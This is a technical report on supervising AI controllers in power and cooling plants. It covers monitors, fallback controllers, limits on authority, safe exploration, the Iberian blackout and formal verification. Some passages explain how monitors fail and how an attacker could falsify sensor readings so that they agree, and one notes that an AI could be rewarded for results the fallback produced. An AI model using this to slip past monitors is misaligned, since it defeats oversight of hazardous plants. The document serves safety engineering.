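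The disagreement is about how complete the monitor is. A monitor that works for any command makes any future behaviour tolerable, as Adelard requires. The 552.4 °C threshold meets this requirement because its calculation already includes the AI's worst command. The 568 °C threshold does not. Engineers could easily have chosen it after watching an AI that never used the heater at high temperatures, but that AI may start to do so if it keeps learning.

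The black-box argument is also weaker for hazards that nobody listed. Ten thousand hours of trouble-free operation with a fixed network is some evidence that the network does not wear out pumps or excite vibrations in ways the monitor cannot detect. Once the network changes, that evidence applies only to the old version. Continued learning is therefore easiest to justify in a slow, well-understood machine with separate protection. The training software must also exclude periods when the fallback was in control, or the AI will be rewarded for results the fallback produced.

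Adelard also doubts that a conventional fallback will exist, because if a conventional system could do the AI's job, the owner would presumably use it. The AI would therefore probably hand over to a person. This is a good objection for an AI that interprets camera images. It applies less to a turbine or boiler whose old controller ran the plant adequately and used only 1% more fuel. But someone has to keep the old controller's settings up to date as the plant changes, and that is easy to neglect when the controller runs only a few hours a year.

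### What the monitor watches

Adelard distinguishes three kinds of monitor. An *environment monitor* checks that the AI's inputs and surroundings are within the range where the AI is known to be safe. For a grid battery, it might check that the air temperature is above 0 °C and that all the cooling pumps are available. A *health monitor* checks the AI's internal state for signs that the AI is uncertain or outside the conditions it can handle. A *behaviour monitor* checks the AI's outputs against fixed bounds, such as a maximum charging current.

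Instruments must be able to check these conditions, just as they check the limits of an operating envelope, but this is difficult when the inputs are complex. For example, an object detector may need good lighting, but checking whether an image is well lit can be harder than checking a single number. Adelard suggests changing the surroundings in such cases, for instance by installing lamps and a light meter.

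A health monitor usually relies on a confidence value. Designers can train the network to produce one, calculate it from the strength of the output signal, or measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Adelard warns that this value is at best an approximation, and that engineers should not treat it as a probability or use it in reliability calculations. Because the value comes from the AI or depends on its outputs, a fault in the network can also corrupt both the command and the confidence value.

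A behaviour monitor avoids this dependence, but fixed bounds cannot catch every wrong output. A charging current of 200 amperes may be within the bounds but wrong for a nearly full battery. For some outputs, Adelard expects that only another AI system, perhaps a simpler one, could do the monitoring.

Monitors can also give early warning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *safety performance indicators*, which track smaller claims that support the main safety claim. For a self-driving car, the main claim might be that it does not hit pedestrians, and a smaller claim might be that it stays at least a metre away from them. If the car often comes closer, something in the design or the safety case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. The battery's owner could similarly count how often the cells come within 2 °C of the handover temperature.

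### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Neural networks can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data, so a monitor can look for such inputs and hand over to the fallback controller when it finds one. Adelard advises against relying heavily on this method, called *out-of-distribution detection*. The detector learns from the same data as the AI, so it has many of the same weaknesses. All the methods also assume that the training data has the same distribution as the data in operation, which is often in doubt. Some also make the AI's predictions less accurate.

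The problem is worse when unfamiliar readings are rare. Suppose that one reading in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of ordinary readings. Out of a million readings, it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

Unfamiliar inputs are also not always dangerous. A turbine may be running normally on an unusually cold morning. A combination of temperature and rate of temperature rise may also be outside the safe set even though it is familiar. Adelard recommends making the AI more robust and using the hazard analysis to work out what would happen if the AI received an unfamiliar input that went undetected. If a battery fire would result, the battery needs a temperature limit that works without the detector.

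### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that checks the plant once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the monitor will cause about 32 needless handovers to the fallback controller a year. Each handover loses some of the AI's savings and disturbs the plant. Frequent false alarms also tempt operators to widen the thresholds or switch off the monitor.

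The simplest remedy is to require two bad checks in a row before a handover. If the errors were independent, this would reduce needless handovers to about one in 32,000 years. Real errors are seldom independent. For example, a loose wire that corrupts one reading will probably corrupt the next. The second check also takes time, which lowers the vessel's threshold from 568 to 566 °C in the example without a heater.

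Returning control to the AI also needs a rule. If the AI resumes as soon as the vessel cools to 567.9 °C, it may heat the vessel back up to the threshold, and the two controllers will alternate every few seconds. Engineers prevent this by setting a lower temperature for returning control, such as 540 °C, or a minimum time under the fallback. They also start the fallback from the current valve positions, since a controller that has been idle for weeks may otherwise move the valves suddenly.

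Bloomfield and Rushby note that simple guards tend to intervene abruptly, and recommend placing a gentler layer in front of them. Nuclear plants usually have such a layer, called a *limitation system*. The control system runs the reactor efficiently, the limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe envelope while it keeps running, and the shutdown system acts if that fails. The safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system, but the limitation system almost certainly reduces how often the plant needs it. In a plant with separate protection, the monitor and the old controller do much the same job as the limitation system.

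The AI must also take the monitor into account. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that correctly calculates that a manoeuvre is safe, but must choose another because the first would trigger the emergency brakes. A plant's designers could give the AI the handover threshold as an input and reduce its reward for each handover.

### Faulty and falsified readings

These thresholds work only if the readings are correct. If the AI and the monitor share a thermometer that is stuck at 540 °C, the AI will keep heating the vessel and the monitor will never react. Handing control to a fallback that needs the same thermometer does not help either. The last fallback is therefore often a fixed command that requires no measurement, such as full cooling.

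Bloomfield and Rushby consider a guard much easier to trust if it relies on conventional instruments. An AI-controlled aircraft that must stay within a block of airspace can have such a guard, because an ordinary navigation system provides its position. A self-driving car usually can't, because recognising pedestrians requires AI. Most energy equipment is like the aircraft, since ordinary sensors measure temperature, pressure and voltage. But a battery monitor would depend on AI if it used a neural network to estimate core temperature, as Ahamed and Roy's charging controller does. A thermometer on the casing, used with a larger safety margin, would be less precise but easier to trust.

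Extra sensors help if the software combines their readings sensibly. With three thermometers, the monitor can use the middle reading and so ignore a single wildly high or low value. Three identical thermometers may still drift together, and even with different types of components, Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that they fail independently. They also describe a case where software combined sensor data badly. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber car first detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her. Its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, so it never correctly predicted her path.

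A monitor can also check sensor readings against physics. If a boiler puts 100 kilowatts into water flowing at one kilogram per second, the water must warm by about 24 °C. If the thermometers show a rise of only 10 °C once conditions are steady, then a thermometer, the flow meter or the power reading is wrong. The check does not identify which one, but the mismatch is a reason to switch to the fallback controller.

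An attacker can falsify readings to hide a danger, or to fake one and force a handover. University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a defence that runs two environments on one processor. One runs ordinary functions, while the other, which is small and secure, monitors them and acts if they break a safety or security rule. This protects the monitor from an attacker who has taken over the AI's software. It would not by itself help if the attacker had altered the signal before it reached the processor. Someone who knows the boiler formula can also falsify all three readings so that they agree.

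### A safe state to fall back to

A fallback controller also needs a safe state to bring the plant to. A gas boiler can switch off its burner and keep its pumps running. A large steam turbine can disconnect and slow down, but its shaft must keep turning slowly while it cools, or it will bend. A reactor must keep its cooling running long after the chain reaction stops. Repeating the last command is the easiest fallback to build, but it is safe only as long as the plant can tolerate that command.

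Handing over to a person takes longer because the operator has to notice the alarm, find out what is wrong and choose a command, while the plant continues to change. If this takes two minutes, the AI must always keep the plant at least two minutes away from danger, or an automatic controller must hold the plant steady until the operator acts.

Disconnecting from the grid is usually the safest action for a piece of equipment, but it can endanger the grid. This happened on a small scale in California in 2016, when solar inverters disconnected because of a brief fault, and on a much larger scale in Spain and Portugal.

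### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel to investigate. The panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), call it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the 472-page report and gives this sequence:

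| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power oscillates in two episodes. Operators cut exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage and cuts off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
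| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The collapse was self-reinforcing because of the way plants handled reactive power. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing it. Many Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. A plant with a ratio of one to five, for example, absorbs 20 megavars at 100 MW, 10 at 50 MW and none once it disconnects. Each plant that disconnected to protect itself from high voltage therefore raised the voltage for the others, and more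 of them disconnected.

Some plants disconnected earlier than they should have. According to Power Magazine, the panel found protection settings below the voltages that the rules required plants to withstand, and some plants tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Spanish rules let the 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so even correct settings left little margin.

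The remaining defences were too slow or were meant for another problem. Shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. The operators had no time to connect the rest. The emergency schemes that disconnect customers worked as designed, but they were meant mainly for a shortage of generation. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More rotating mass in the generators would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of Europe.

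AI played no known part in the blackout. The panel's tree of causes does not include AI, but it does include the manual switching of the reactors. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* also lists a lack of automation as a factor. According to Ara's *The Spanish government approves the report*, a Spanish government committee found security weaknesses but no evidence of a cyberattack.

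The blackout still matters for the design of fallback controllers, because an AI controller could easily repeat the pattern. Suppose the AI at a solar park adjusts reactive power to the voltage, and the fallback is the park's old fixed ratio of reactive to active power. When the voltage rises past the monitor's threshold, the monitor hands control to the fallback, and the park stops responding to voltage just when the grid needs it to. If a hundred parks use the same product with the same threshold, they may all switch within a second of each other, even though each park could pass its own safety tests.

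Three weeks later, North Macedonia had a blackout, which ENTSO-E (2026) traces to running the transmission grid above its 420 kV limit. The high voltage tripped every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks, showing how quickly one shared condition can disconnect all of them.

A better fallback for the solar park would be a conventional controller that still responds to voltage. The expert panel recommends this kind of control for generators wherever possible, along with automatic switching of shunt reactors and checks that protection settings match the grid's needs. The park still has to disconnect if high voltage lasts too long, because it can destroy the transformer and leave the plant unable to help restore the grid. The park's owner knows what voltage the transformer can survive but not what the grid will need, so the owner and the grid operator have to agree on the voltage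 threshold and the delay before disconnection.

The panel also recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, to find faulty settings before they contribute to a collapse. Owners of AI-controlled plants could investigate handovers in the same way. A needless handover during normal operation does little harm, but it may reveal a threshold that would disconnect the plant in an emergency.

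## Limiting an AI system's authority and widening it with evidence

Handing control to a fallback controller removes all of an AI's authority at once. Owners can also limit that authority from the start by restricting what the AI controls, how far and how fast it may change settings, when it may run, whose approval it needs and whether it may keep learning.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller for large cooling plants. Its tests by Google, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the building-controls company Trane, at a university and a commercial building, show what each restriction does. At each site, chillers make cold water and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Every five minutes, the AI sets targets such as the water temperature and the number of pumps, and the existing automation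 operates the equipment to meet them.

### What each restriction prevents and costs

The AI never chose the order in which the chillers start. That order can change only every few weeks, while the AI's model predicts 15 minutes ahead. Written rules also set how many chillers ran, because a chiller may not switch on and off more than once in two hours. Keeping these choices from the AI prevents mistakes that would show up only beyond those 15 minutes, but it also gives up any savings from better choices.

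At one site, the AI could set each chiller's water temperature between 4.4 and 11.1 °C. A range like this rules out extreme commands, but a tighter one can block useful ones. At times the water in the main supply pipe could be no warmer than 7.2 °C, and a chiller's own thermometer read 1.1 °C higher than the pipe's. The AI learned to set the chiller to 8.3 °C so that the pipe's thermometer read exactly 7.2 °C. A cap of 7.2 °C on the chiller would have prevented this and used more energy. But if the pipe's thermometer were the faulty one, the water would be too warm, and the cap would have kept it within the limit.

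A limit on the rate of change protects valves and motors from wear and gives a monitor more time to react, but it also slows the response to an emergency. If a valve may move by only 5 percentage points every 30 seconds, opening it from 20% to 80% takes six minutes. A fallback controller therefore usually needs a higher rate limit than the AI.

Luo and colleagues' controller saved the most energy in cool weather at low load. At high load, the equipment runs near its maximum, which leaves little to optimise. Excluding the AI on the hottest afternoons would therefore give up its smallest savings and avoid relying on it when the plant has the least spare capacity. On a power grid, excluding the AI at high load could give up its largest benefits, because better control may be most valuable when the lines are nearly full.

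An operator who must approve each of the AI system's commands can catch one that is wrong for reasons no sensor detects, such as a repair crew working on a pump. But a command every five minutes means 288 approvals a day, and an operator who has approved thousands of good commands will probably stop examining them. Approval works better for rare decisions, such as switching a chiller plant to its winter mode.

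**No learning after installation.** A ban on learning keeps the tested network in control, but the AI can't adapt when deposits build up in a heat exchanger or a technician recalibrates a sensor. Luo and colleagues instead retrained their model every day. They wrote dozens of tests from engineering knowledge, for example that running two chillers at low load must use more energy than running one, and used the combined score as their main criterion for deploying a new model. An owner could adopt the tests without the daily retraining, and keep each version fixed until a new one passes them.

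Restrictions can make an AI acceptably safe without making it useful. For an AI that tunes settings, Adelard's condition is that every combination of settings in its range be safe. A random number generator confined to the same range would also meet this condition. Showing that the AI is worth having requires separately measuring its performance against that of the controller it replaces.

### Google's cooling control

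Google gave an AI system control of its data-centre cooling in stages. In the first stage, the AI recommended settings and operators decided whether to apply them. Google DeepMind (2016) reported a 40% cut in cooling energy, which reduced the site's overhead (the energy that does not reach the computers) by 15%.

Operators found that carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without that work. By 2018 the AI was issuing the commands itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud take readings from thousands of sensors and predict how different combinations of commands would affect energy use. The software discards low-confidence commands, then checks the best remaining ones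 against limits written by the operators. The data centre's local control system checks them again against its own limits, so a fault in the cloud software alone should not let an unsafe command through. Operators can leave AI mode at any time, and the site's older rules then take over.

Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it expected to allow later, accepting smaller savings. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%. Gasparik and colleagues credit the growing amount of data, but part of the rise may be seasonal, because they compare the results with a historical baseline and one operator praised the AI for exploiting winter conditions. It is also unclear from these figures whether direct control saves more or less than advice did, because the 40% came from a separate test. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026)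 warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve.

The later trials with Trane used a fairer comparison. The AI and the old rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and load. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building, although Trane had tuned the old controller beforehand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as evidence for reinforcement learning. It does not count Google's data centres, because it found no public primary source showing that the controller there used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues, however, call their core algorithm similar to the one in the data centres.

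A Trane operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept any of the AI's commands. The plant automatically returned to the old controller if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted command. Either company could also switch the AI off, and then only Trane could switch it back on.

### Views from the power industry

Google's record applies only partly to power plants, because a data centre that overheats loses computers and money. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, argues that nuclear plants could still use AI for some control tasks if it is confined. The example is a learned controller that keeps the level steady in a chemical plant's tank, where a conventional controller could not be used. Nuclear risk analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Bye argues that if the controller has few inputs and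 outputs, engineers can answer the first two questions by testing it for that one use, and backup safety systems deal with the consequences. The safety claim may then depend on the conventional systems instead of the AI.

The argument is strongest for very small tasks. A controller with three inputs of 100 values each has a million possible input combinations, and a computer that tests a thousand per second can test them all in 17 minutes. With ten inputs of ten values each, the same computer would need nearly four months. Bye also asks what criteria would show that a system is confined, since it may have hidden links to the rest of the plant. For instance, a tank controller that switches its pump too often could disturb the power supply of a safety pump on the same circuit.

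Suppliers describe the limits of AI differently, and their statements are also marketing. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* presents AI as support for operators' decisions that does not control the process directly, which would keep it at Google's first stage. Emerson sells conventional control systems, so it has an interest in keeping them central. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) reports that Mark Robens of Siemens Energy thinks AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected data. That view leaves room for direct control, and Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* already adjusts combustion valves itself.

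### Learning on running equipment

An AI needs data on the effects of different commands to choose well among them, and a plant's records may lack it. The old controller at Luo and colleagues' sites kept giving many of the same commands, so the first models learned to predict energy use from the weather and load, regardless of the commands. One of the team's remedies was to train only on data collected while the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

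Deliberate exploration can supply the missing data quickly. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) let a controller learn on the server floor of a working Google data centre. For three hours it changed fan speeds and water valves at random, within a range taken from past operation and with a maximum change per step. Cooling then cost about 7% less under a model trained on those three hours than under one trained on a week of ordinary records, in periods when temperature and pressure were close to target. Each model was in control for only about a day, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Where no records exist, Lazic and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious range and expanding it gradually.

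Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its controller in a simulator because a controller learning on real equipment might breach service requirements or let temperatures become unsafe. This protects the equipment during training, but the controller inherits the simulator's errors.

### Exploring a gas turbine from safe ground

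Limiting an AI to a fixed range of commands is enough only if the plant stays safe whatever the AI does within that range. Many machines don't meet that condition. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2008 paper by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at Siemens, proposed a way to explore such machines safely.

Their test was a very simple simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber begins to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. Fuel f lies between 0 and 1, and at each step the controller raises it by 0.05, lowers it by 0.05 or leaves it alone. The humming h then depends on the new fuel setting:

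next h = the larger of (2 × f × h) and (f ÷ 5)

Humming therefore grows when fuel is above 0.5 and fades when it is below. The reward favours fuel and penalises humming, and a reward below −1 counts as damage:

reward = 4f² − ((h − f ÷ 5) ÷ 5)²

Suppose fuel is at 0.8 and humming is at 4. The reward is high, at 1.97, but even if the controller cuts fuel at every step from then on, humming climbs to 6.0, 8.4 and 10.9, and the reward at the third step is about −3. At this fuel level, humming counts as damage only above about 9.6, but the turbine can recover only if humming is no higher than about 2.0. Humming levels between these two values are in the limit region but outside the safe set.

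The *safety function* keeps the AI out of such states. Before the AI tries an unfamiliar command, the function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the AI gave the command once and a backup controller then took over. If the estimate is below −1, the AI does not try the command. The estimate covers everything that happens under the backup controller, whereas Dalal and colleagues' safety layer looks only one step ahead. To make the estimate, the software records the lowest reward after each command it has tried and fits a curved surface through the nearby results.

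The *backup policy* takes over when the AI reaches an unfamiliar state and returns the turbine to familiar ones. In the first experiment, a fixed rule stood in for a plant's existing controller. It raised fuel when the level was 0.4 or below and lowered it otherwise. Fuel eventually alternated between 0.40 and 0.45, where humming fades, and the rule earned an average reward of 0.725 per step. In the second experiment, the software learned a backup from 324 steps recorded by a teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so it might produce a policy that includes a disastrous step if the total is high. Hans and colleagues therefore trained the backup to maximise the lowest future reward.

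The AI explores in *levels*, starting from a state at level 0. A new state reached by trying a command is one level above the state before it, while a new state reached under the backup keeps the same level. The AI tries every command that the safety function allows at one level before it starts on the next. To reach a state with untried commands, it plans a route through the states it has already visited, or finds one by reinforcement learning.

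Neither experiment ever damaged the simulated turbine, and both explored large parts of its range. Hans and colleagues then trained controllers on the collected data with two methods:

| Training method | Average reward, fixed backup | Average reward, learned backup |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Neural network | 1.166 | 1.166 |
| Best possible | 1.166 | 1.166 |

Holding fuel steady at 0.5 earns only 1.0. To average 1.166, a controller must raise fuel above 0.5 for a few steps and lower it again before the humming builds up. The fixed rule never does this in steady operation, so a controller could not have learned the pattern from that rule's records alone.

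The second experiment explored a smaller region because its learned backup controller could return the turbine to safe operation from fewer states, which made the safety function reject commands earlier than necessary. Improving a plant's backup controller therefore enlarges the region that an AI can safely explore.

The simulation has only two variables and no randomness, which makes it a far easier problem than a real turbine. The safety function also doesn't indicate how wrong its estimates might be, as Hans and colleagues acknowledge. Their patent application, *Method for the Computer-Assisted Exploration of States of a Technical System* (Hans, Schneegass and colleagues, 2010), says the method is meant especially for real operation, with the existing controller as a possible backup. The application is not evidence that Siemens ever ran the method on a working turbine.

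### Expanding only where predictions are certain

A *Gaussian process* can supply the missing error estimate. It predicts a quantity from measurements at similar settings and attaches a standard deviation, which is small close to the measurements and grows further away. A cautious rule then permits a setting only if:

predicted value + 3 × standard deviation ≤ limit

For example, suppose a vessel with a limit of 600 °C has run at up to 50% heater power (these figures are also invented). At 55%, the model predicts 570 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. Adding three standard deviations gives 585 °C, so the AI may try that setting. At 60%, the model predicts 580 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C. The total is 610 °C, so the rule blocks the setting even though the prediction is within the limit. Once the vessel has run at 55%, the standard deviation at 60% might fall to 5 °C. If the prediction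 stays the same, the total falls to 595 °C and the permitted region grows to include 60%.

*Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, 2015) uses a Gaussian process to sort settings into safe and unsafe regions, and derives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The researchers intended the method for engines and gas turbines but tested it on a pendulum. *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2025) describes tuning the thermal system of a battery-electric vehicle on a physical test bench. A barrier function shortened each step as the system neared its limit, while a Gaussian process picked the direction likely to yield the most information. The result was within 2% of the best possible efficiency. In simulation, the method took 28% less time than random exploration.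 It requires one setting that engineers already know is safe.

The same idea works with neural networks. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter to avoid both failures and any region where their learned model is uncertain. As data accumulates, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter blocks less. On two simulated tasks, their method had about a hundredth as many failures during training as established methods. A turbine owner still couldn't accept even a few failures that destroy the machine.

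All these methods depend on the uncertainty estimate being right. A Gaussian process usually assumes that the quantity changes smoothly between settings. If humming starts suddenly at 57% power, measurements at 50 and 55% may show no sign of it, and the model will give a wrong prediction with low uncertainty. Engineers who suspect such a threshold need to find it by analysis, or approach it in steps too small to do damage.

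### Learned boundaries in fusion

Fusion researchers sometimes have to learn the boundary of safe operation from data. In a tokamak, a tearing instability breaks up the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma and can end in a *disruption*, a sudden loss of the plasma that may damage the machine. The onset of the instability depends on many changing quantities, so a short list of maximum values doesn't describe it well. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a network on past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict how likely an instability was. A second network learned to keep the predicted likelihood below a threshold while maintaining high plasma pressure, and then controlled real plasmas.

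Learning a boundary this way requires examples of both safe and unsafe states. DIII-D is a research machine that has produced many unstable plasmas, but no owner would damage power turbines to collect training data. Optimising an AI against a learned boundary adds another risk, because training pushes the controller towards states with high reward and low predicted danger, including some where the predictor underestimates the danger.

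Newer work at DIII-D puts conventional checks around the learned parts. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes software that has run five kinds of experiment, including ones that used a reinforcement-learning controller and a new tearing-instability controller that uses fixed rules to respond to a learned prediction. The AI is at the top of three levels and can only make requests, such as a total heating power. The middle level can accept or reject a request according to configured limits, and the lowest level computes the hardware commands. Before running a network, the software checks whether its inputs are physically possible and recent. If an essential measurement is missing, the network does not run in that cycle. These checks limit the effect of a bad prediction, though they do not make the learned boundary more accurate.

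Another option is for people to set the limits and let the AI find a path within them. In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to shut down a simulated plasma in SPARC, a tokamak that was not yet operating. People set limits on quantities known to be correlated with disruptions, and the controller stayed within them even in a more detailed simulator. Wang and colleagues favour using reinforcement learning to build a library of shutdown trajectories in advance, because engineers can examine the trajectories before the machine runs.

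### What justifies a wider limit

A record without failures is limited evidence that an AI is reliable. If an AI gives n independent commands without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. An AI that gives a command every five minutes on alternate days for three months gives about 13,000 commands, so a perfect record would show a failure rate below roughly one in 4,300. Bye puts the failure rates that nuclear control requires at around one in a million. Demonstrating that would take three million commands without a failure, or more than 28 years of continuous control at the same pace.

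The record also covers only the old range. Ten years without trouble below 200 MW is weak evidence that 210 MW is safe, because vibration or steam conditions may differ there. Evidence for a wider limit has to cover the states it would add. This requires a hazard analysis and a new safe-set calculation for those states, then a trial in small steps with the protection settings unchanged and the fallback tested from the new states.

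Sometimes the evidence shows that an existing limit was a mistake. Luo and colleagues started with 59 limits on commands and 24 on measurements, which the facility managers had never had to write down before. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted command. Several times, the team also found that the old controller had given commands that the limits forbade the AI to give. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. The old controller's record is good evidence that the plant tolerates such commands, provided the AI would not use them for longer or more often than the old controller did.

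In all these cases, people set the limits. Google's operators wrote them for their data centres, and the managers of Trane's sites helped to set theirs. At DIII-D, engineers own the hardware and researchers request the conditions they want, and the three levels of software follow that division. Leaving the limits to people is sensible for power plants too. An AI's developer gains from wider limits, so whoever is responsible for the equipment should decide whether to widen them. The owner of a US reactor also needs the regulator's approval to widen a limit in the operating licence.

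Whoever widens a limit should also write down the conditions for narrowing it again. For example, after replacing a pump, recalibrating a main sensor or installing a retrained neural network, an owner might return to the old range until tests show that the evidence for the wider range still applies.

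## Verifying the set, the filter and the controller

The claim that an AI controller cannot destroy the heated vessel described earlier is really four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | For the vessel | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The limits prevent the harm | The steel holds at every temperature up to 600 °C | Material tests and hazard analysis |
| Some permitted command always keeps the plant model in the safe set | From any state in the set, full cooling keeps the model at or below 600 °C | Mathematical proof |
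| The software enforces the set in time | The filter calculates the rule correctly and the cooling starts before the deadline | Proof for the program, tests for the hardware and wiring |
| The real plant matches the model | Full cooling slows the temperature rise by 0.1 °C per second each second | Measurements, repeated as the plant ages |

Only the claim about the model is purely mathematical. Calculation cannot prove the claims about the steel and the real plant, but tests can refute them or make them more credible. Establishing one claim does not establish the others. For example, a proof that the temperature stays below 600 °C does not make the plant safe if a weld fails at 590 °C.

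Engineers can more easily test whether the plant matches the model if they assume less in the proof. If they prove safety for a cooling effect of only 0.08, the safe set is smaller, but the proof stays valid as deposits build up in the cooler, as long as a regular test shows an effect above 0.08.

Proof can cover much of the software claim, because a program is a mathematical object. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme discussed below, Ammann cites seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that the code meets its specification, and it withstood sustained attacks by testers in a project that included a manned helicopter. Ammann adds that the effort such proofs require has grown steeply with the size of the program, which favours a safety filter of a few lines over a large one. Proving the code correct does not rule out a loose cable, or a second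 route by which commands reach the valve without passing through the filter.

### Checking a barrier function by machine

To check a barrier function, a computer looks for a counterexample, meaning a state in the set at which every permitted command breaks the function's rule. The vessel's function, h = 600 − T − 5r², changes at the rate −r + 10rc while the temperature is rising, where c is the rate at which cooling reduces r. At full cooling, c is 0.1 and the rate is exactly zero, so the algebra shows that h need not fall in any of the infinitely many states with rising temperature. If the cooler manages only 0.08, h changes at −0.2r. At 580 °C and 2 °C per second, h is zero and still falling by 0.4 per second, so this state is a counterexample. Replacing the 5 in the formula with 6.25 fixes the function by making the rate zero again.

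The equations for real plants are often too complicated for this. A program can instead divide the set into small boxes and calculate a bound on the worst result in each box. If the bound satisfies the rule, the program has proved the rule for the whole box. If not, either the box contains a counterexample or the bound is too crude, so the program splits the box and repeats the calculation on the smaller boxes.

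This method needs some slack. The vessel's formula only just satisfies the rule at the edge of the set, so even a slight overestimate would make the check fail there. Using 5.1 instead of 5 leaves room for error and gives up only 0.4 °C when the temperature is rising at 2 °C per second. For a linear plant and a set with flat sides, the program can check only the corners instead of the boxes, for the same reason that Tabas and Zhang could average corner commands.

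Checking a barrier function is usually much easier than finding one. The search can therefore use unreliable methods, such as neural networks, because the check will catch a bad result. *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) trains networks to produce energy functions, which show whether a grid's generators will settle after a disturbance. Whenever the check finds a counterexample, the method adds it and some neighbouring states to the training data and trains the network again. The check is a formal proof on small grids but only a test on large ones.

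### Bounding what a neural network can output

An AI controller behind a sound filter doesn't need this kind of verification, because the safety claim depends on the filter. Verification matters when there is no filter, or when the filter or monitor contains a neural network, such as one that estimates a battery's core temperature.

Many neural networks consist of neurons that add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. Each neuron can output at most 1, so a simple bound on the total is 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active at the same time.

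A better method draws a straight line above each neuron's response. The lines here are (1 + x) ÷ 2 and (1 − x) ÷ 2, which add up to 1 for every x. This bound is tighter because it accounts for both neurons sharing an input. In larger networks, the lines leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum, which a program can narrow by separately considering the cases where a neuron is active or inactive.

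Verifying a neural network exactly is difficult because there are so many cases. Once a program fixes which neurons are active, the network becomes a linear formula, but 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive states. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. A widely used tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds on each neuron's output with splitting the problem into cases. It returns a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown" if it runs out of time.

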